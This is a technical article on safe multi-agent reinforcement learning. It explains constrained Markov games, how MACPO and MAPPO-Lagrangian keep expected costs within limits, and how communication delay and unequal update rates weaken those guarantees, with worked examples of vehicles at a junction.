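# Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning under communication delay and unequal update rates

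## The safety problem and the three kinds of timing

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-maker, or agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Multi-agent reinforcement learning does this for several agents in a shared environment. The safe, or constrained, version adds a second number, the cost, which records harm or risk at each step, and requires the agents to keep their costs below set limits while pursuing reward. Researchers have proved safety guarantees for some of these methods, but the best-known guarantees assume that agents share current information and learn in a coordinated order. Real networks of vehicles, robots or radio transmitters often break both assumptions, because messages arrive late or not at all and machines run at different speeds.

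Two vehicles, A and B, approaching a junction without traffic lights illustrate the difficulty. Each vehicle is an agent, and the *state* consists of both vehicles' positions and speeds. At regular steps each vehicle chooses an *action* (brake, hold speed or accelerate) according to its *policy*, a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. An *episode* is one approach and crossing. The vehicles earn reward for getting through quickly, and a vehicle incurs a cost when it comes too close to the other or has to brake dangerously hard. Buildings hide the vehicles from each other, so each relies on the other's radio messages. Under the 2025 specification from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, vehicles broadcast their position, speed and heading between one and ten times a second. If B's last message put it 40 metres from the junction but B is now 30 metres away,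 A may act on the message and pull out into a gap that has already closed.

### The constrained Markov game

The usual mathematical model for such a situation is the constrained Markov game, which Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, set out for agents that share one reward. In state $s$, each agent $i$ draws an action $a^i$ from its own policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid s)$. The joint policy is the product of the individual ones,

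$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi^i(a^i \mid s),$$

so that, once the state is given, the agents draw their actions independently. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and the joint action $\mathbf{a}$; the word "Markov" refers to this independence from earlier history. All agents receive the same reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, while agent $i$ pays its own costs $C_j^i(s, a^i)$, where $j$ numbers the different costs that one agent may have (one for closeness, say, and another for hard braking). The agents look for the joint policy with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy, for every agent $i$ and every cost $j$,

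$$J_j^i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, C_j^i(s_t, a_t^i)\right] \le c_j^i .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over random starting states, actions and transitions, and $c_j^i$ is the cost limit. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, gives later costs less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 1 incurred a hundred steps from now counts as about 0.37. A joint policy that meets all these conditions is *feasible*.

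In this definition, B's cost function does not include A's action, but A can still raise B's costs because A's action helps determine the next state. Gu, Kuba and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light, which may not put other cars in immediate danger but can disrupt traffic and cause hazards soon afterwards. At the junction, B incurs no extra cost at the moment A pulls out. Half a second later, A is across B's path, and every action still open to B has a high cost. B's expected cost therefore depends on A's policy, and B cannot keep it below the limit through its own actions alone.

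Other papers include the connection between agents in the cost. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent's cost depends on the joint action, and *Co2PO* (2026) uses a single safety cost for the whole team. These versions suit collisions better, since a collision depends on what both vehicles do at the same instant. However, A now needs to know B's current action as well as the current state to work out the immediate cost of its own action.

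The policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid s_t)$ already has a requirement of this sort. Its input is the full state at time $t$, which includes the other vehicle's current position. A vehicle that depends on radio messages does not have that information.

### Safe on average and safe in every state

The condition $J_j^i(\pi) \le c_j^i$ limits an average, so a policy can meet it even if some episodes end very badly. Suppose that a crash costs 100, an uneventful crossing costs nothing, and the limit is 25 per episode, ignoring discounting. A joint policy that crashes in 10 of every 100 episodes has an average cost of 10, well within the limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use these numbers in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* to explain why they measure both the overall mean and the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, which is 100 in this example.

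The gap also appears in trained policies. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the standard single-agent methods for keeping expected cost within a limit. When Tetteh and Fleming tested policies from this method on a simulated navigation task with a limit of 25, the mean cost was 19, but the mean over the worst tenth of episodes was 139. The policies also performed poorly, with an average return of 2.9. Three other methods averaged about 25, but their mean costs of 47 to 52 exceeded the limit.

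Safety in this averaged sense is *expected-cost safety*. *State-wise safety* is stricter and requires that the system never enter a forbidden state. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) expresses it as a limit on the cost of every step in every run, and includes collision avoidance for cars among such constraints. A policy that crashes even once in a million episodes fails this standard. An intermediate option requires the total cost of an episode to stay below a bound with at least a chosen probability. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists this option among the common constraints.

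Setting the expected-cost limit to zero removes the difference mathematically, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if practically every run has zero cost. In practice, a zero limit can severely reduce the reward, according to the 2022 review, and no finite number of test episodes can confirm that the limit is met. For example, a hundred episodes without a crash are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true crash rate of nearly 3%. Designers who need state-wise safety therefore often add a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would break a safety condition.

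### Safety during training and afterwards

Training produces a sequence of policies, and the agents have to run each one to gather data for the next. Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish between methods that become safe only once learning has converged and methods that keep every intermediate policy safe. The distinction hardly matters in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time, but it matters for vehicles that keep learning on the road, because they use every intermediate policy in real traffic.

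Both senses of safety can apply to either period. For instance, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety during learning as keeping the expected cost of every policy selected for execution within the limit, and states that individual runs may exceed it. Gu, Kuba and colleagues likewise prove that each successive joint policy of their idealised algorithm keeps every agent's *expected* cost within its limit.

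A learner that must stay within a limit throughout training faces an awkward problem, because the direct way to find out the cost of a new policy is to run it. Many methods instead compute a *surrogate cost*, an estimate from data gathered under the old policies, which is reliable only while the new policy remains close to the old one. The usual measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For one state it is

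$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}}) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)},$$

which equals zero when the two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they move apart. If B has two options, braking and not braking, and an update raises the probability of braking from 0.50 to 0.55, the divergence is about 0.005. Raising it to 0.60 gives about 0.020.

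A *trust region* is the set of new policies within a chosen divergence $\delta$ of the current policy $\pi_k$:

$$\overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k, \pi) \le \delta .$$

The bar indicates an average over the states the agents visit. If the change is the same in every state, $\delta = 0.01$ allows the smaller of B's two updates but not the larger. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) starts from a limit that applies separately at every state, then adopts the average as a practical approximation, which performed similarly in its experiments. The approximation has a drawback for safety because an average can allow a large change in a state that agents seldom visit, and near-collisions should be rare.

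The other common device is the *Lagrange multiplier*, a learned price on cost. With expected reward $J_R$, expected cost $J_C$ and limit $d$, the learner solves

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.5, each extra unit of expected cost cancels half a unit of reward. The learner raises $\lambda$ while the measured cost exceeds the limit and lowers it, never below zero, when the cost is under the limit. In the ideal problem, only policies that respect the limit can be optimal, because $\lambda$ can grow without bound and make any other policy infinitely bad. Tetteh and Fleming point out that this reasoning gives no guarantee for neural networks, and that two policies with equal mean costs produce the same change in $\lambda$ even if their worst episodes are very different.

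### What agents exchange

The most common way to organise multi-agent learning is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, uses the phrase broadly. Agents may use any information during training, including each other's policies, and afterwards each acts on its own history of observations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a central *critic* learns to estimate future reward or cost from the full state and all agents' actions. The agents no longer need the critic after training. Amato contrasts this approach with two others. In fully centralised control, each agent's action can depend on everyone's information even during execution, and communication is assumed to be fast, free and perfect. In fully decentralised learning, each agent trains alone.

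Message delay arises mainly when the trained agents communicate during execution, or when training is spread over several machines instead of running in one simulator. In Co2PO, agents communicate during execution by writing to a shared blackboard, but only when a hazard triggers it. They post short signals about their state, their intention and whether they will yield. *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distributes the training among the agents. Each agent passes policy parameters and multipliers only to its immediate neighbours, over links that change with time, and keeps local estimates of the other agents' values. Information from a distant agent has to pass through several others, so these estimates can lag even if every message is instant.

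Across such systems, the exchanges that matter for safety are:

- **States**, such as B's position and speed.
- **Actions**, including intended ones, such as B's plan to yield.
- **Policy parameters**, the numbers that define B's policy, from which A can predict B's behaviour in situations that have not yet come up.
- **Cost estimates**, such as B's estimate of its own expected total cost.
- **Multipliers**, the current prices on B's costs, which A needs in order to weigh harm to B against the shared reward.

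### Delay, decision rate and learning-update rate

*Communication delay* is the time between when a message is sent and when it is available to the receiver. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, distinguishes it from observation delay, where an agent's own measurements are late, and action delay, where a command takes effect late. With a communication delay of $\tau$ steps, A works from B's state at time $t-\tau$. The Markov property then fails from A's point of view, because what happens next depends on what B did after sending the message. *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026), a study of cooperative driving at an intersection, simulates delays of 60 milliseconds for state messages and 30 to 180 milliseconds for messages about intentions. A vehicle at 50 km/h covers 2.5 metres in 180 milliseconds.

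Delay can make all five exchanges stale, but not equally. A moving vehicle's position changes continuously, so a 180-millisecond lag always introduces some error. A multiplier changes only when its owner runs a learning update, so if updates come once a minute, the same lag is almost harmless.

The *decision rate* is how often an agent chooses a new action. Suppose A chooses ten times a second and B twice. B then carries out each choice for half a second, and by the end of that time its action is based on a state and an action of A's that are half a second old. A faster radio would not help, because B has already received newer messages but has not yet acted on them. A slow decision rate does not make policy parameters, cost estimates or multipliers more out of date.

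Differences in the *learning-update rate*, which is how often an agent changes its policy parameters, have the opposite effect. Suppose A updates after every thousand episodes and B after every ten thousand, with instant messages and equal decision rates. Each vehicle always has the other's current position. But by the time B updates again, A has changed its policy ten times, and B's cost estimate, multiplier and policy are all based on an outdated version of A. This lag is more naturally measured in updates than in time. *Policy staleness* is the number of updates that another agent, or the learner itself, has made since the version in use. Ten small updates may matter less than one large one, so the count is only a rough guide to how much behaviour has changed.

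### Age of information

A short communication delay does not ensure fresh information, because a receiver also has to wait for the next message. The *age of information* captures both effects. If the newest data that A holds about B at time $t$ was generated at time $u(t)$, its age is

$$\Delta(t) = t - u(t).$$

*Age of Information* (Yates, Sun et al., 2020) traces much of the research on this measure to work on safety messages between cars. The age climbs steadily and drops whenever a newer message arrives, so its graph over time looks like a saw blade. It does not drop to zero, because the new message has already spent time in transit. Just before each drop, the age peaks at the gap between the previous message and the new one, plus the new one's delay.

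If a link has a delay of 20 milliseconds and carries one message a second, the age of A's latest information about B ranges from 20 to 1,020 milliseconds and averages 520. If a second link has a delay of 200 milliseconds but carries ten messages a second, the age ranges from 200 to 300 milliseconds and averages 250. A's information is about half as old on average over the second link, even though its delay is ten times longer.

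ETSI's rules for vehicle messages deal with part of this problem. A vehicle sends a new message early if it has moved more than 4 metres, turned more than 4 degrees or changed speed by more than 0.5 metres per second since the last one, so a car at 50 km/h would normally transmit about three times a second. When the radio channel is crowded, however, congestion control can raise the minimum gap between messages to one second. With the same 20-millisecond delay, the car could then travel 14 metres from a reported position before receivers get a newer one. Lost messages have a similar effect. *Robust Analog Beamforming for Periodic Broadcast V2V Communication* (2021) notes that, when delay is negligible, the age of the information is the time since the last successful reception. Five losses in a row at ten messages a second therefore push the age past half a second.

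Sending messages more often does not always keep the receiver's information fresh. Yates and colleagues explain that a source that transmits as fast as it can may fill the network with a backlog, so that each message is already old when it arrives, and that sending fewer messages would then give the receiver fresher information.

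## How constrained multi-agent policy optimisation keeps costs below their limits

The best-known method for constrained Markov games is Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO). Gu and colleagues introduced it with a simpler related method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, and researchers in 2026 still compare new methods with both. MACPO has an idealised form, in which every update provably keeps expected costs within their limits, and a practical form for neural networks, which replaces most of the quantities in the proof with estimates.

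### Agents update one at a time

Each iteration begins with the agents running their current joint policy $\pi_k$ and recording states, actions, rewards and costs. From these records they estimate *advantages*. The advantage of a joint action is

$$A_\pi(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q_\pi(s,\mathbf{a}) - V_\pi(s),$$

where $Q_\pi$ is the expected total reward if the agents take $\mathbf{a}$ now and follow $\pi$ afterwards, and $V_\pi$ is the expected total if they follow $\pi$ from the start. A positive advantage means that the action beats the team's usual behaviour.

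To find each agent's contribution, MACPO puts the agents in an order $i_1, \dots, i_n$ and adds their actions one by one:

$$A_\pi(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{h=1}^{n} A_\pi^{i_h}\bigl(s, \mathbf{a}^{i_{1:h-1}}, a^{i_h}\bigr).$$

The $h$-th term is the change in expected reward from fixing agent $i_h$'s action, given the actions of the agents before it, while the agents after it still sample their actions from their current policies. The identity holds for any reward function.

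Suppose vehicles A and B at the junction have an expected reward of 5, and B yields four times in five. If A pulls out, their reward is 10 when B yields and −10 when B does not. The expected reward when A pulls out is therefore $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$, so pulling out has an advantage of $6 - 5 = 1$ for A. Once A has pulled out, yielding has an advantage of $10 - 6 = 4$ for B. The two advantages add up to the joint advantage of the two actions, $10 - 5 = 5$.

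B's advantage depends on A's action, so B needs to know how A will behave after A's update. MACPO therefore draws a random order at each iteration and updates the agents in sequence. The first agent improves its policy against the others' old policies, and each later agent takes account of the new policies before it. Agent $i_h$ chooses the policy that maximises

$$L_{\pi_k}^{i_{1:h}}\bigl(\pi_{k+1}^{i_{1:h-1}}, \pi^{i_h}\bigr) - \nu\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}\bigl(\pi_k^{i_h}, \pi^{i_h}\bigr), \qquad \nu = \frac{4\gamma \max_{s,\mathbf{a}} |A_{\pi_k}(s,\mathbf{a})|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

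Here $L$ is the *surrogate return*, the average of the agent's advantage term over the states that the old joint policy visited, with earlier agents' actions drawn from their new policies. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence between the agent's old and new policies in any state. The new policies lead the agents into different states from those used to compute $L$, and the penalty compensates for this difference. An agent that keeps its old policy scores zero, so its best choice scores at least zero. The agents' scores add up to a lower bound on the change in expected reward, so expected reward cannot fall.

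### The bound on expected cost

For costs, Gu and colleagues derive a separate bound, Lemma 4.3. Suppose that the joint policy changes from $\pi$ to $\bar\pi$, and let $\kappa^h = D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi^h, \bar\pi^h)$ be the size of agent $h$'s KL step. Then

$$J_j^i(\bar\pi) - J_j^i(\pi) \;\le\; L_{j,\pi}^i(\bar\pi^i) + \nu_j^i\,\bigl(\kappa^1 + \dots + \kappa^n\bigr), \qquad \nu_j^i = \frac{4\gamma\, M_j^i}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

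The left side is the change in agent $i$'s expected cost. The first term on the right is its surrogate cost,

$$L_{j,\pi}^i(\bar\pi^i) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_\pi,\; a^i \sim \bar\pi^i}\bigl[A_{j,\pi}^i(s,a^i)\bigr],$$

which estimates how much the agent's own new policy adds to that cost. The cost advantage $A_{j,\pi}^i(s,a^i)$ is the extra expected cost of taking $a^i$ in state $s$, and $M_j^i$ is the largest absolute value it takes. The distribution $\rho_\pi$ weights states by how often the old joint policy visits them, with later visits discounted. The last term is an allowance for error. It adds up the KL steps of all $n$ agents, because any of them can steer the system into states that the old data cover poorly.

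By the time agent $i_h$ updates, the agents before it have used up part of this allowance. Its new policy must therefore satisfy

$$L_{j,\pi_k}^{i_h}(\pi^{i_h}) + \nu_j^{i_h}\,\bigl(\kappa^{i_1} + \dots + \kappa^{i_h}\bigr) \;\le\; c_j^{i_h} - J_j^{i_h}(\pi_k).$$

The right side is the agent's slack, the distance between its current expected cost and its limit. In the brackets, $\kappa^{i_h}$ is the agent's own KL step, and the KL steps of the agents that moved before it make up the safety margin. The published pseudocode multiplies those earlier steps by the earlier agents' coefficients, but the proof uses $i_h$'s own. A second condition caps the agent's KL step to leave slack for the other agents. The cap is the smallest value, over the other agents and their costs, of the slack divided by the coefficient $\nu$ for that cost. For an agent that has already moved, the slack also accounts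 for its surrogate cost.

For example, let vehicles A and B each have a limit of 25, an expected cost of 20 and a coefficient of 39,600. A moves first, with a KL step of 0.0001 and a surrogate cost of 0.5. The KL step adds 3.96 to the bound on each vehicle's cost, and the surrogate cost adds 0.5 to A's, so the bounds rise to 24.46 for A and 23.96 for B. This leaves 0.54 below A's limit and 1.04 below B's. B's step must respect both limits, so its KL step can be at most $0.54/39{,}600$, or about 0.000014. If B brakes with probability 0.50, its new probability must lie between about 0.497 and 0.503. An agent that moves early can use most of the room below the limits, and the random order prevents the same agent from always doing so.

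Theorem 4.4 states that across a sequence of joint policies produced in this way, expected reward never decreases and every agent's expected costs stay within their limits at every iteration. The proof assumes that the agents know the exact advantages for every state and action, measure the largest KL divergence over all states, solve each maximisation exactly, and start from a joint policy that satisfies every cost limit. The pseudocode also allows starting policies that exceed a limit, but the proof does not cover them. If another agent already exceeds its limit, the first agent to update has a negative KL cap, so even leaving its policy unchanged would violate the cap.

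The lemma holds only under a further condition that its statement omits. The cost advantage averages over the other agents' *old* actions, so the surrogate cost leaves out the immediate effect of their new actions on the next state. Suppose B can only hold its speed and incurs a cost of 1 one step after A pulls out. With $\gamma = 0.99$, raising A's probability of pulling out from 0.10 to 0.15 raises B's expected cost from 0.099 to about 0.149. But B has only one action, so its cost advantages are all zero, which makes its surrogate cost and $\nu$ zero too. As a result, the lemma incorrectly bounds B's new expected cost at 0.099.

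The inequality holds if an agent's cost advantage does not depend on the other agents' actions in the same step. Otherwise, the surrogate has to use the advantage of the joint action, averaged over all the agents' new policies. Each agent updating its policy would then have to estimate how the update affects the other agents' costs as well as its own, which requires more shared information than MACPO provides for.

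### The practical algorithm

Computing the largest KL divergence over millions of states is infeasible, so practical MACPO uses a trust region that limits the average divergence to a threshold $\delta$. It also drops the KL terms from the cost condition, including the margin for earlier agents, and requires only $J_j^{i}(\pi_k) + L_{j,\pi_k}^{i}(\pi^{i}) \le c_j^{i}$.

Each agent then solves a simplified problem for the change $\Delta$ in its network parameters:

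$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_j + b_j^\top \Delta \le 0 \;\text{ for every cost } j, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta .$$

The vector $g$ is the gradient of the surrogate return, $b_j$ is the gradient of the surrogate cost, and $d_j$ is the amount by which the current cost exceeds its limit (negative if the cost is below the limit). The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average KL divergence. The reward and cost estimates are therefore linear in the update $\Delta$, while the KL estimate is quadratic. The solution has the form $\Delta = \frac{1}{\lambda} H^{-1}(g - Bv)$, where the columns of $B$ are the cost gradients, and the agent recomputes the multipliers $\lambda$ and $v$ at each update.

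Because the linear approximations can be inaccurate, the agent then runs a backtracking line search, shortening the step until the sampled reward objective improves and the sampled constraints hold. If the problem has no feasible solution, the agent instead takes a recovery step, which reduces cost as much as the KL threshold permits, without regard to reward.

If the policy has a single parameter, with $H = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0065$, the KL condition allows a change of at most 0.114 in either direction. If the cost rises by 20 per unit of the parameter, an agent with a slack of 1 can increase the parameter by only 0.05. An agent that exceeds its limit by 3 would have to reduce the parameter by 0.15, which is more than the KL condition allows. The recovery step reduces it by 0.114, which lowers the cost by about 2.3, so the agent remains over its limit until at least the next iteration.

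All the agents in an iteration use the same batch of data. The algorithm accounts for an earlier agent's new policy by multiplying each recorded advantage by the ratio of the new to the old probability of that agent's action. If A's probability of braking rises from 0.50 to 0.55, records in which A braked count 1.1 times as much when B updates. The next agent's update uses the product of A's and B's ratios, and so on.

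### MAPPO-Lagrangian

MAPPO-Lagrangian keeps the sequence but avoids the matrix $H$, whose size grows with the square of the number of network parameters. It combines reward and cost in one advantage,

$$A^{(\lambda)} = A^{i_h} - \sum_j \lambda_j \bigl(A_j^{i_h} + d_j\bigr),$$

and maximises a clipped objective,

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min\bigl(r A^{(\lambda)},\; \mathrm{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A^{(\lambda)}\bigr)\Bigr],$$

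in which $r$ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, as in the experiments, the agent gains nothing by raising a good action's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value. Clipping removes the incentive for large changes but does not strictly prevent them.

In the pseudocode, an agent resets its multipliers $\lambda_j$ to zero at the start of its turn, then alternates between policy and multiplier updates. The original paper lists a multiplier learning rate of 0.001, but *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) reports that the official code uses $10^{-7}$. At that rate the multiplier barely changes, so its initial value largely determines how much weight safety receives.

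### How far the proof covers the practice

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest cost advantage of 1, the coefficient in the cost bound is

$$\nu = \frac{4 \times 0.99 \times 1}{(1 - 0.99)^2} = 39{,}600 .$$

In their simulated-robot experiments, Gu and colleagues set the KL threshold to 0.0065. A single agent that uses the whole threshold adds at least $39{,}600 \times 0.0065 \approx 257$ to the bound, since the largest divergence over all states is never smaller than the average. The cost in those tasks is 0 or 1 at each step, so the discounted total can never exceed 100, and at this step size the bound does not exclude any possible total.

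When an agent has a slack of 1, an update can be certified only if the whole team's KL steps add up to at most 0.000025, about 1/257 of the threshold for one agent. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in probability, so the difference in behaviour is smaller but still large. B could raise its braking probability from 0.50 to about 0.504 under the certified limit, and to about 0.557 under the threshold.

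*Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a tighter inequality in its proof for a later variant. This halves the coefficient to 19,800, but the allowance is still about 129. Sampling error, local approximations and finite line searches weaken the guarantee further, as *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) points out.

In practice, MACPO controls cost mainly by feedback. If an update raises the cost too far, the agents detect the excess in the next batch of data and correct it. This feedback also captures effects of other agents' actions that the surrogate cost misses, but only after the agents have run the unsafe policy. The correction depends on a recent, accurate cost estimate, and only experiments can show how well it works.

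### The original experiments

Gu and colleagues built two benchmarks. Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, based on a physics simulator, divides the joints of one robot among several agents. Its tasks use a four-legged Ant, a longer ManyAgent Ant and a two-legged HalfCheetah, each divided in three ways. The Ant robots run along a corridor and incur a cost of 1 whenever they come within 1.8 metres of a wall or topple over. HalfCheetah incurs a cost of 1 when it is less than 9 metres from a moving obstacle. Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite does the same for robot arms. The arms must lift or stack objects, or insert a peg into a hole, without entering forbidden areas.

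The comparison included three methods that ignore costs: IPPO, in which agents learn independently; MAPPO, which adds a shared critic; and HAPPO, which updates agents in sequence. Over five random seeds, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian brought costs to about zero on the MuJoCo tasks and nearly zero on the two-arm peg task, while the other three largely violated the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and more than MAPPO on the Ant tasks, but neither safe method earned more than HAPPO on any task.

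Both methods started from unsafe policies and soon brought costs down to the limits. MACPO's cost fell steadily, but MAPPO-Lagrangian's five gradient steps per update were sometimes too few early in training. These runs show that both methods can learn safe policies, but they do not confirm Theorem 4.4's guarantee that every policy is safe from the first iteration. The runs also do not meet the condition missing from Lemma 4.3, because the costs depend on the position of a body that all the agents move together. The agents were trained in simulation and updated in the prescribed order.

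### What later variants change

According to Zhao, Yang and colleagues, MACPO's approximations often make its updates infeasible, and the recovery steps then waste samples. Their method, MAFOCOPS, simplifies the computation. It first works out the best new policy, whether or not the agent's network can represent it. This policy multiplies each old action probability by a factor that rises with the action's reward advantage and falls with its cost advantage. The agent then trains its network to match this policy by gradient descent, without second derivatives. The agents still update in sequence. On the MuJoCo tasks and a set of simulated robot hands, again with five seeds, MAFOCOPS met the cost limits and had the best overall reward. MACPO's performance declined when six agents controlled the ManyAgent Ant.

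MACPO's networks also have a fixed input size, so a policy trained for three agents cannot control ten. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) replaces the fixed input with a graph that links each agent to nearby agents, obstacles and its own goal. The paper's method, SS-MARL, also extends the recovery step to several costs. It gives each violated limit a weight that grows exponentially with the excess, so if two limits are exceeded by 1 and 2, their weights are about 0.27 and 0.73.

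In a navigation task with three agents, SS-MARL had an average cost of 2.06 and all agents reached their goals in every test. A recurrent version of MACPO had a cost of 7.72 and succeeded in 87% of tests, even though it had access to global information. A model trained with three agents still succeeded more than 90% of the time with 96 agents, with fewer than five collisions per agent. This is a useful result for scalability, but the training limit was one collision per agent in episodes half as long.

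Neither variant suits a task that permits no violations at all. With a limit of zero, the measured cost can never fall below the limit, so a Lagrange multiplier can rise but never come down. Zhang and colleagues argue that the growing multiplier inflates the gradients and destabilises training. Their method, Def-MARL, uses an extra variable $z$, an upper bound on the task cost (the negative of reward). It seeks the smallest $z$ for which some policy satisfies

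$$\max\{h(\pi),\; J(\pi) - z\} \le 0,$$

where $h$ is the worst safety violation at any time and $J$ is the total task cost. Because $z$ is added to the cost and does not multiply it, a large value does not inflate the gradient.

During execution, each Def-MARL agent chooses $z$ using a learned estimate of its own worst future violation. In six simulated tasks with three agents, between 97.9% and 99.0% of agents stayed safe for the whole run. In a corridor test with three real drones, Def-MARL succeeded from all 16 starting positions, while a decentralised controller that planned ahead with a model of the drones succeeded from 62.5% of them. Def-MARL aims for safety in every state, but cannot guarantee it because the learned estimate can be wrong. In theory, the agents should share their values of $z$ and use the largest, but skipping this exchange made little difference in the simulations.

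SafeDiSTL assigns shared team costs to individual agents. When three robots push a package into an obstacle, a joint cost does not show which robot should change course, and penalising all three equally can stop them from making progress. Zheng and colleagues calculate how sensitive the safety margin is to each agent's action and divide each increase in cost in proportion to these sensitivities. If the team cost rises by 0.3 and the sensitivities are 6, 3 and 1, the agents receive costs of 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, which average 0.3. The calculation needs a complete episode and either a differentiable model of the environment or extra simulator runs to estimate the derivatives.

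### Where MACPO stands in 2026

Three 2026 papers use MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian as baselines, and two of them report separate figures for each. In *Co2PO*, simulated robots must run quickly without exceeding a speed limit. Zheng and colleagues use three tasks, with six seeds for each: package transport, navigation by four agents that must stay within communication range, and traffic control for a city centre with limited capacity.

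| Test | Measure | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits (*Co2PO*) | Best return within the cost limit | 738 | 1,593 | 1,709 |
| | Final cost | 6.94 | 1.54 | 12.30 |
| | Peak cost during training | 79 | 2 | 231 |
| Transport, one obstacle (Zheng and colleagues) | Reached goal safely | 0% | 7.0% | 35.6% |
| Navigation (Zheng and colleagues) | Reached goal safely | 4.4% | 32.8% | 43.9% |
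| Traffic (Zheng and colleagues) | Trips completed, relative to MAPPO | 47.6% | 42.5% | 71.4% |
| | Time over capacity, relative to MAPPO | 0% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

MACPO's best results were in the traffic task, where it never exceeded capacity and completed more trips than MAPPO-Lagrangian. In the transport task it neither reached the goal nor stayed safe, with a collision-free rate of only 9.1%. In the speed-limit tests, MAPPO-Lagrangian beat MACPO on all three measures, including peak cost, which matters most for safety during training. Co2PO achieved a higher return but incurred much higher costs during training.

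The transport comparison is not entirely even, because SafeDiSTL's agents share one network while each agent in the two baselines has its own. However, a version of SafeDiSTL that kept the shared network but blamed all agents equally reached the goal safely in at most 5.6% of episodes, so most of the improvement appears to come from how SafeDiSTL divides the cost among agents.

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, study how much experience the methods need. Their agents learn a simulator of the environment and train mostly inside it. With the same amount of real experience, this method had a lower cost than both baselines in 23 of 24 combinations of StarCraft battle and casualty limit. On speed-limit tasks, all three methods met the limit, but the new one earned 2.8 to 12 times as much reward as the baselines. In StarCraft, no method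 met a limit of zero casualties, and the new method met only 5 of the 12 looser limits. Keeping expected cost below a limit therefore remains difficult even when every agent has current information.

### What must be current and shared

For an iteration of MACPO to work as designed, the agents need the following information, all from the same iteration $k$:

- The joint policy $\pi_k$ that produced the data. Every agent must have used its current policy while the team gathered the batch, because the expected costs, the state frequencies and the old action probabilities all refer to $\pi_k$.
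- The reward and cost advantages under $\pi_k$. Estimates for an earlier joint policy describe teammates who behaved differently.
- The new policies of all agents earlier in the order. Agent $i_h$ needs them for its surrogate return. In practice, the product of their probability ratios on the shared batch is enough.
- The KL steps of those earlier agents. The idealised algorithm needs them for the safety margin, while practical MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian leave them out.
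- The cost position of every other agent: its limits, expected costs and coefficients, plus its surrogate costs if it has already moved. The idealised algorithm uses these to cap each KL step, and the practical versions omit them too.
- The update order. All agents must follow the same random order, wait for those before them to finish, and begin the next batch only after the last agent has updated.

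## When agents update their policies out of step

MACPO's guarantee requires the agents to wait for one another. Agents that receive messages late, or learn at different speeds, may have to update without knowing how much the others' policies have changed. The bound on expected cost still applies to them, but no agent can calculate it, because it depends on policy changes that the others have not yet reported.

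### Simultaneous updates

Suppose that five agents update at the same moment from the same data. One of them has a cost limit of 25 and an expected cost of 24, and each agent's KL step adds a penalty of 0.3 to the bound on that cost. If the agent counts only its own step, it can let its surrogate cost rise by 0.7, because 24 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 25. The full bound includes the steps of all five agents:

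$$24 + 0.7 + 5 \times 0.3 = 26.2 .$$

To bring this down to 25, the agent would have to lower its surrogate cost by 0.5. If the first agent in MACPO's sequence raised its surrogate cost by 0.7, it would use up all the slack. The cap on later KL steps would then make the other four agents keep their old policies, but no agent applies that cap when all five update at once.

The agents no longer have a certificate (a bound that stays within the limit), but their new cost may still be within the limit. It can be anything up to 26.2, and may well be below 24, for instance if the other four agents have become more cautious. The penalty allows for the worst effect that policy changes of this size could have, and most do much less harm.

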